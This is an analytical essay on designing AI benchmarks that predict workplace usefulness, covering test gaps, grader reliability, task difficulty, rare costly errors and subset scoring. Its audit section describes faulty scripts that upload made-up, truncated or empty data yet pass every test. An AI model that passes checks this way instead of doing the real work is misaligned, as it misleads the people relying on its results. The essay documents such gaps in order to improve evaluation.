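| Tested setting | Under what conditions does the model work? | it gets the file users.csv, login details and a simulated cloud service; the task starts with a written request and ends before real use |
| Required work product | What must the work leave for the next person or system? | a script that runs, and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
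| Evaluated result | What does the score check? | six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

Comparing the last two rows shows the problem. The request is to upload a particular list, but no test checks the uploaded rows against it. To confirm this, the researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, as did the correct solution, but one extra check caught the faulty scripts.

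A benchmark can leave a requirement unchecked without being faulty. Hua and colleagues classify these omissions by where the requirement comes from. If it comes from the task or the benchmark's own claims, they call the omission an evaluation gap, and the designer should either add the check or claim less. If it comes only from the wider job, they call the omission a scope boundary. For example, one GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving grants to different applicants. In a real agency, someone would have to approve and archive the tool, but GDPval doesn't claim to test that, so leaving it out is a scope boundary. The task also requires the tool to suit every type of applicant, but its public rubric doesn't check this, so that omission is an evaluation gap.

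The team then read the tests for all 25 public Integration tasks. In 12 tasks, the tests checked everything that the source data determined. In the other 13, they checked only part of it (10 tasks) or none of it (3 tasks), so a model could alter the data and still pass. Most of those 13 involve lists of records, whereas most of the fully checked tasks involve a single record or value. One of the 13 tasks is to create an archive of customer support tickets. A script that never opens the ticket system, uploads an empty table and reports zero tickets passes all 14 of that task's tests.

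The audit is careful. Two authors judged the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of 25, and after they clarified the definitions, a third author agreed on all 25. But they ran faulty scripts for only two tasks and judged the rest from the test code. The audit also shows only what the tests would accept, so the published scores would still be correct if every model copied the data faithfully. Users can't tell from a score whether a model did this, which is probably what a company moving customer records between systems cares about most.

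Engineers asked to rate the upload task could reasonably have called it practical, because companies do this kind of work routinely. They would have noticed the gap only if they had also seen the tests. It would be a small extra step to ask practitioners, "If a colleague's work passed these checks, would you use it?"

Expert graders are less likely to miss such errors, but a benchmark can lose information when it turns their judgements into a score. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work could do serious harm, for instance through a wrong diagnosis. In about 26%, the expert judged the work bad and unfit for use. In nearly half, the expert found it acceptable but worse than the professional's, and in 23% the expert preferred the model's version. The win rate counts all of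 these as the same loss. Two models with equal win rates could therefore differ greatly in how often they make a dangerous mistake, which may be what matters most to a hospital.

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader because experts are expensive. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares such graders with 45,796 ratings that workers gave to AI answers on tasks from their own occupations. Even when adjusted for graders that were too generous or too strict, the models' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variation comes from disagreement among the workers, which no grader could predict. But 8.5% is low enough that designers should check an automatic grader against practitioners in their own field before relying on it.

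### Has anyone tested the claim directly?

The central claim is that scores on tasks with high practicality ratings predict workplace results better than scores on tasks with low ratings. No published study appears to have tested this. The studies above show that particular tests predict poorly, and why, but none both varies the practicality of the tasks and measures results at work.

Tests for job applicants give some reason to think that practical tasks make scores a better guide to real work. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), work-sample tests, in which candidates do a piece of the job, are among the better predictors of job performance, although estimates vary. However, research on performance tests in education has found that doing well on one task only weakly predicts how someone will do on another. Scores on a benchmark with a few very realistic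 tasks could likewise be weak predictors of performance on other tasks, even if every practitioner approved of the benchmark.

Practical tasks may not be necessary to predict how well a model does real work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring abilities such as memory and reasoning separately, then comparing them with what each workplace task requires. If this works, an artificial memory test that doesn't resemble legal work might predict how a model handles a 300-page contract.

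The closest to a direct test comes from programming. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this interruption to compare the same developers with and without Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 69.2%.

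Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that were accepted, or merged, within seven days. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to account for changes that affected everyone. Access to Fable 5 was associated with a merge rate 1.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

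This result is weaker evidence against the benchmark than the title suggests, because there was little room for improvement. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed about 35% fewer tasks than Opus 4.8. If it had also cut the share of unmerged pull requests by 35%, the merge rate would have risen by 2.6 points, well inside the confidence interval. The result from the interruption is therefore compatible both with the benchmark gain carrying over fully to real work and with it not carrying over at all.

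Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next, which gave a more precise estimate. The newer models had higher benchmark scores, but the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2), and the number of merged pull requests per week didn't rise significantly. This is better evidence that the benchmark gains weren't matched by gains in merges, though the developers chose when to switch, so other things may have changed at the same time.

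A merge is also a rough measure of useful work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied, not whether the better model saved time or produced code that was easier to maintain. Hua mentions another study in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for tasks set by researchers by about 8%.

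Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give AI agents work that the older model can already do. If so, a benchmark of everyday pull requests might have predicted the result better than SWE-Bench Pro did, because both models would have scored above 90% on it. That would support choosing tasks by how often practitioners do them, but nobody has tested this, and a single pair of models couldn't settle the question. Fable 5 led by only 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another coding benchmark. Hua attributes this small lead largely to safety refusals, after which Opus 4.8 took over in one run out of five, so the closer match with the result may not mean that Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a better predictor.

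A proper test would need many models, two sets of tasks and a measure of real work. In contract review, it could go like this:

1. Lawyers rate 200 contract tasks for practical value. The researchers pick 50 from the top of the list and 50 from the bottom, with similar formats, lengths and spreads of scores between models.
2. They run 20 models on both sets and on a general test.
3. For six months, several legal departments assign incoming contracts to the models at random. Lawyers who don't know which model they have been given correct its reviews.
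4. The researchers record how many minutes each correction takes, how many reviews the lawyers reject and how many serious mistakes come to light later.
5. They compare how well each set of tasks predicts these results, and whether either one predicts better than the general test.

To separate the three conditions for a useful score, the researchers could run every task twice, once with a tidy summary and once with a realistic file and a manager who answers questions, and have both a program and lawyers grade each memo. Each model would have eight scores, and comparing them would show whether better tasks, better conditions or better grading improves prediction the most.

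Testing even 20 models would give only a rough answer. If one set's scores correlated at 0.6 with the lawyers' correction times, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 10 models, the interval would include zero. The study could detect a large advantage for practical tasks but probably not a small one, so other researchers would need to repeat it in fields such as accounting and journalism.

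Grading would be a large part of the cost. Running 100 tasks under two conditions with 20 models would produce 4,000 memos, which would take 2,000 hours to mark at half an hour each. Lawyers could mark a random fifth of them in 400 hours. The study could still use confidential contracts if the departments did what Alaa and colleagues suggest for hospitals, which is to run the public benchmark's models on their own files and publish only how well the benchmark predicted the results.

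## When should something other than practicality decide?

Practicality ratings are a good default for choosing tasks, but designers also keep tasks because the work is expensive, because models find it hard, because it isolates one skill, or because a mistake would do great damage. Any of these reasons can justify a task that practitioners rate low. For example, a legal department might want to test a model on a product recall, even though its lawyers handle one about once a year and wouldn't call it typical work. But if designers apply these reasons without limit, they can fill a benchmark with tasks that few practitioners need.

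### Economic value or workers' wishes

GDPval selects occupations by total wages. Patwardhan and colleagues defend a focus on economic value by noting that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Figures on adoption and growth therefore arrive late, while a test of valuable work can show what models can do before most employers use them. Wage statistics also don't depend on how much workers know about AI.

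Li and colleagues built JobBench from duties that workers want to delegate. They object that benchmarks that select tasks by economic value and score the finished product are "telling a replacement story", because their designers treat the agent as a stand-in for the employee. Li and colleagues would rather treat employees as experts on which parts of their jobs to hand over.

This criticism is only partly fair. JobBench's agents also complete their assignments alone, and an employer could cut staff based on either score. Li and colleagues warn against using their own results to decide whether AI can replace workers.

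Their better argument is that a benchmark gives developers a target, and without one based on workers' wishes, developers may neglect work that people would gladly give up. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of the chatbot Claude around the start of 2025. They also matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to work tasks, and 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had relatively little desire to automate.

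Another weakness of wages is that they measure the cost of labour rather than what is at stake. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage, which gives an average of $391 per task. By that formula, a nurse who earns $42 an hour and spends two minutes checking a patient's allergies does $1.40 worth of work. GDPval did not select tasks by this figure, but a benchmark designer who did would drop the allergy check early.

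### When workers, employers and clients disagree

If a law firm's partners want cheaper contract review, its junior lawyers want to delegate their time sheets, and its clients want quick answers in plain English, each group would choose a different benchmark.

Workers and AI experts have different views. Shao and colleagues asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do the same tasks, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with how much workers wanted to delegate them. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Neither group represented employers or clients.

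Workers have good reasons for some of these preferences, but the reasons aren't always about the quality of the work. People were less willing to delegate tasks if they enjoyed them or if losing them might threaten their jobs. In arts, design and media, the average rating for willingness to delegate was above the midpoint for only 17.1% of tasks. A benchmark that followed those ratings would leave out most creative work. If publishers used AI for that work anyway, writers would have no test results to show how badly it did.

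Clients usually have a say in a benchmark only through professionals. *PRBench* asked experts for questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients ask them. Questions framed as coming from non-expert users make up 26% of the finance set and 47% of the law set, but experts wrote those too. A client might have asked something vaguer, or left out the fact that decides the case.

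Whose view should count depends on the decision. Employers' costs matter most for a purchase, while workers' preferences matter most for deciding which duties to automate first. The people who suffer from an error, often clients or patients, should have the most say in judging how bad it is. Benchmark designers who want to serve all three groups can collect ratings from each and publish them separately, since an average would hide any disagreement.

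### Tasks that models find hard

If every model passes a task, it can't show which model is better or whether models are improving. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *MultiFinBen*, complain that FinBen, an earlier collection of finance datasets, had eight for textual analysis and that models could score above 60% on seven of them without seeing any examples. They selected datasets for their own benchmark as follows:

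1. They averaged the scores of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on each dataset.
2. They called a dataset easy if the average was above 60, hard if it was below 20 and medium if it was in between.
3. For each combination of medium (text, image or audio), language, kind of task and difficulty, they kept the dataset with the largest gap between the two models.
4. If several datasets had similar gaps, they kept the one with lower scores, to leave room for improvement.

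The rule removes duplicates and still keeps some easy tasks, but it does not factor in what analysts need. Suppose two models both score 85 on sorting invoices, but one scores 90 and the other 50 on judging the mood of headlines. Both datasets count as easy, and the rule keeps the headline dataset because its scores differ more, even if every accountant would prefer the invoice dataset.

The rule also favours small datasets, because chance produces larger gaps between models' scores on them. Several of MultiFinBen's Spanish and Greek datasets have only about 50 items. If two models each have a true accuracy of 50%, the gap between their scores on 50 items has a standard error of 10 points.

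Peng and colleagues report that performance falls from 31.24% on easy datasets to 6.63% on hard ones. They used model scores to define the difficulty levels, so much of that fall was inevitable.

The "Hard" subset of *PRBench* is circular in a similar way. *PRBench* ranks its questions by the average score of all the models tested and puts the lower-scoring half of each field in the subset. The top scores are 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law on the full set, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the hard subset. If the same model leads on both sets, it scores about 0.63 on the easier half of each field. A newer model would have an advantage on the hard subset, because its questions are the ones the older models did worst on.

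Contributors to Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, care about why a task is hard. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) asks for tasks that are "hard for interesting reasons" and that a professional would recognise as paid work. Some authors make a task hard by deleting words from clear instructions until agents fail. A reviewer can detect this by putting the missing fact back. If the task becomes very easy, it was only testing whether the agent could guess that fact.

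Bercovich also objects to tasks that agents fail only because they put a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. The objection is reasonable for a test of problem-solving, but in an accounting office a stray symbol might stop a payment file from loading. Practitioners may care a great deal about a failure that benchmark designers find uninteresting.

A low pass rate doesn't show why a task is difficult. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined the task proposals that Terminal-Bench rejected. Those that reviewers considered too easy had an average pass rate of 64%, while those that were too hard, or whose tests didn't accept other valid solutions, averaged 10%. A designer who kept the tasks with the lowest pass rates would have kept many faulty ones.

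### Useful work that is too easy to keep

A 64% pass rate may be too high for Terminal-Bench, but an office whose agent failed more than a third of its routine jobs would still have a problem to solve. The benchmark's difficulty standard also keeps rising. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) quotes a rule for the third version that a task is too easy if an average undergraduate could solve it in under a few days. Much paid office work would be too easy by that rule.

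*APEX-Accounting* (2026) shows what such a filter can remove. Its designers had 599 candidate tasks, grouped into "worlds", on which leading models scored consistently high. They kept only the worlds on which three of those models scored lowest. They had already removed 24 tasks in which the model should refuse or ask for clarification, partly because there were so few and partly because a person would have to respond. That loss matters too, because accountants routinely ask clients for missing receipts.

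If a benchmark leaves out easy tasks, its score no longer measures how much of the field's work a model can do. Suppose routine bookkeeping makes up 70% of an accounting office's work, and a model gets 95% of it right but only 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 78.5%. If the designer drops the routine tasks, the published score is 40%, and a reader may conclude that the model fails at most accounting.

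If next year's model gets 60% of the hard tasks right, its overall success rate rises to 84.5%. But if the designer swaps the tasks the model can now do for harder ones, its score may fall back to 40%.

The discarded tasks can also matter because of their volume. If an office processes 20,000 invoices a year, a model that is 95% accurate will make 1,000 errors, and one that is 99% accurate will make 200. A benchmark without invoices can't measure that difference.

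Easy tasks cost money to run and rarely change a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that short tests made of the easiest tasks ranked agents surprisingly well, but mainly because many of those tasks were actually of medium difficulty. Designers can therefore leave easy tasks out of a test for ranking models. If they want to describe a field, they should at least state how many easy tasks they dropped and how well models did on them.

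### Artificial tasks that isolate one skill

In LegalBench, Guha and colleagues saw models wrongly judge whether $50,000 is more than $75,000. No lawyer would ask an assistant that question, but the mistake matters because American federal courts can hear many disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake.

LegalBench sorts its tasks by the type of reasoning they require:

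| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does this forum post raise a question about welfare benefits? |
| Rule-recall | What are the requirements for a class action? |
| Rule-conclusion | Given this rule and these facts, what is the outcome? |
| Rule-application | Explain how the rule leads to that outcome. |
| Interpretation | Does this clause give one party the right to audit the other? |
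| Rhetorical understanding | Does this sentence from a court opinion define a term? |

These task types help locate a model's failures. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 89.9 on conclusion tasks, where the instructions supply the rule, but 59.2 on rule-recall tasks. A law firm could compensate for poor recall by giving the model the relevant statutes, but that wouldn't help a model that misapplies them. The scores come from different tasks and an old model, so they illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

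Artificial tasks also let designers change one thing at a time. Six of LegalBench's tasks use the $75,000 rule. The simplest has one plaintiff, one defendant and one claim, and the most complex has two plaintiffs, two defendants and two claims against each defendant. Because the rule stays the same, a designer can see how many parties and claims it takes before a model makes mistakes. Real case files differ in too many other ways to allow this comparison.

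A realistic set of cases can hide a weakness if the model keeps reaching the right answer for the wrong reason. In one invented LegalBench case, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the federal court had no jurisdiction, since the sum was too small. But it also said the women failed the requirement to be from different states because they were from different states. If most cases in a test involved small sums, this confusion would rarely affect the score, but changing the sum to $80,000 would expose it.

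Designers can combine real and artificial material. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They then made 1,000 variants by changing details that shouldn't affect the recommendation. Every model did worse on the variants, a weakness the original cases alone could not have revealed.

The main objection to artificial tasks is that a model may have every skill and still fail to combine them. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that LegalBench tests the steps of legal reasoning independently, while a lawyer has to apply them all to the same facts. An artificial task is worth keeping if its designer can name the real work in which the weakness it exposes would matter. The task's score shouldn't count towards a measure of how well the model does that work.

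### Rare errors and emergencies

Designers who select tasks by frequency tend to leave out emergencies. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance, keeps prompts that are hard for current models but typical and frequent in their field, and excludes edge cases. WORKBank included only tasks that people do at least monthly, so workers could not ask for help with yearly ones.

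The following invented figures for a company's legal department show how much this can matter:

| Duty | Times a year | Chance of a serious error by the model | Cost of an error | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine contract question | 2,000 | 1% | $200 | $4,000 |
| Draft a supply contract | 100 | 2% | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Advise on a product recall | 1 | 10% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

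The recall is only one of 2,101 jobs but accounts for 93% of the expected harm. It would still account for more than half even if an error in it cost only $200,000.

Suppose a second model halves the error rate on routine questions to 0.5% but doubles it on recalls to 20%. The success rate across all the jobs rises from 98.9% to 99.4%, so a benchmark weighted by frequency would rank the second model higher, even though the expected harm nearly doubles, from $214,000 to $412,000.

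This argument's weak point is that the costs and error rates are guesses. People may also check a model's work more carefully in an emergency, or not use a model at all. Designers should therefore ask practitioners whether anyone would use AI in such a situation, including under time pressure.

Savings estimates can be misleading for the same reason. Patwardhan and colleagues note that theirs leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. By their figures, trying GPT-5 first saves about $54 on a task that costs $361 when a professional does it alone. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its deliverables. If the true figure is 1.8% and reviewers miss one catastrophic mistake in ten, the saving disappears once a missed mistake costs about $30,000 on average.

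Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model makes a severe error in one case out of 500, a random sample of 100 cases has an 82% chance of containing no such errors. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 1,500 cases. Benchmark designers do better to seek out dangerous situations.

Tests for harm also have to cover what a model leaves out. In NOHARM, specialists rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Depending on the model, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that covered only dangerous recommendations would have missed most of them.

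### Work that nobody does yet

Practitioners' accounts of their work leave out tasks that have never been feasible. For example, no legal department with 10,000 contracts rereads them all every time a law changes, because it would take months. A model might do it overnight, but lawyers asked about their usual duties wouldn't mention it, and wages can't be used to estimate its value because nobody is paid to do it.

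Shao and colleagues acknowledge that O*NET's list leaves out tasks that may emerge as people work with AI agents. They suggest looking for such tasks in their recorded interviews, where workers described how they would like to use AI. One worker wanted an agent that checks quality reports on genetic sequencing data and flags suspicious samples.

Designers could set aside a few places in the benchmark for proposals like this. A frequency rating would be meaningless for them, so designers could show practitioners a finished result and ask what they would do with it. Some proposals will turn out to be useless, which is a good reason to keep all of them out of the main score.

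### Separate subsets and separate scores

One compromise is to choose most tasks by practicality and add smaller, separately scored subsets of hard, diagnostic and high-stakes tasks. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), which tests models on construction site hazards, breaks its results down by month, site and category because rare hazards otherwise get lost among repetitive common cases. It also distinguishes missed hazards, which put people at risk, from false alarms, which make people stop trusting the system.

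The compromise works only if nobody combines the scores carelessly. Suppose a contract benchmark has 100 ordinary tasks and 20 high-stakes ones:

| | Ordinary tasks passed | High-stakes tasks passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 80.8% |
| Model B | 78 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 80.0% |

Model A wins on the combined score despite failing four times as many high-stakes tasks. Requiring a minimum score on the high-stakes tasks would prevent this.

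Severity can also affect how each answer is graded, though *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that this is rare in tests of agents' safety. PRBench's experts could give a criterion any weight from −10 for a harmful or invalid statement to +10 for an essential point. Such weighting is better than counting all errors equally, but an answer that earned 90 of 100 available points and lost 10 for dangerous advice would still score 80.

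High-stakes errors can also occur outside the subsets labelled high-stakes. *HealthCraft* (2026), a test for emergency medicine, puts 27 of its 195 tasks in a separate category for safety-critical judgement, but that category contains only 137 of the 515 grading criteria that its designers marked as safety-critical. A hospital that checked only that category would miss nearly three quarters of them. Labelling tasks and criteria is therefore better than putting each task in a single group, because a task such as a recall memo can then count as both hard and high-stakes.

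Small subsets also give imprecise scores. A model that passes all 20 high-stakes tasks could still have a failure rate of almost 14%.

Separate scores also let people quote whichever number suits them. PRBench's summary cites the top scores on the hard subset, 0.39 and 0.37, as evidence that models have a lot of room to improve, but omits the top scores on the full set, 0.51 and 0.50. Someone selling a legal chatbot would have an incentive to quote the higher scores. Designers can limit this by naming the main score and setting any minimum for the high-stakes tasks before they test the first model.
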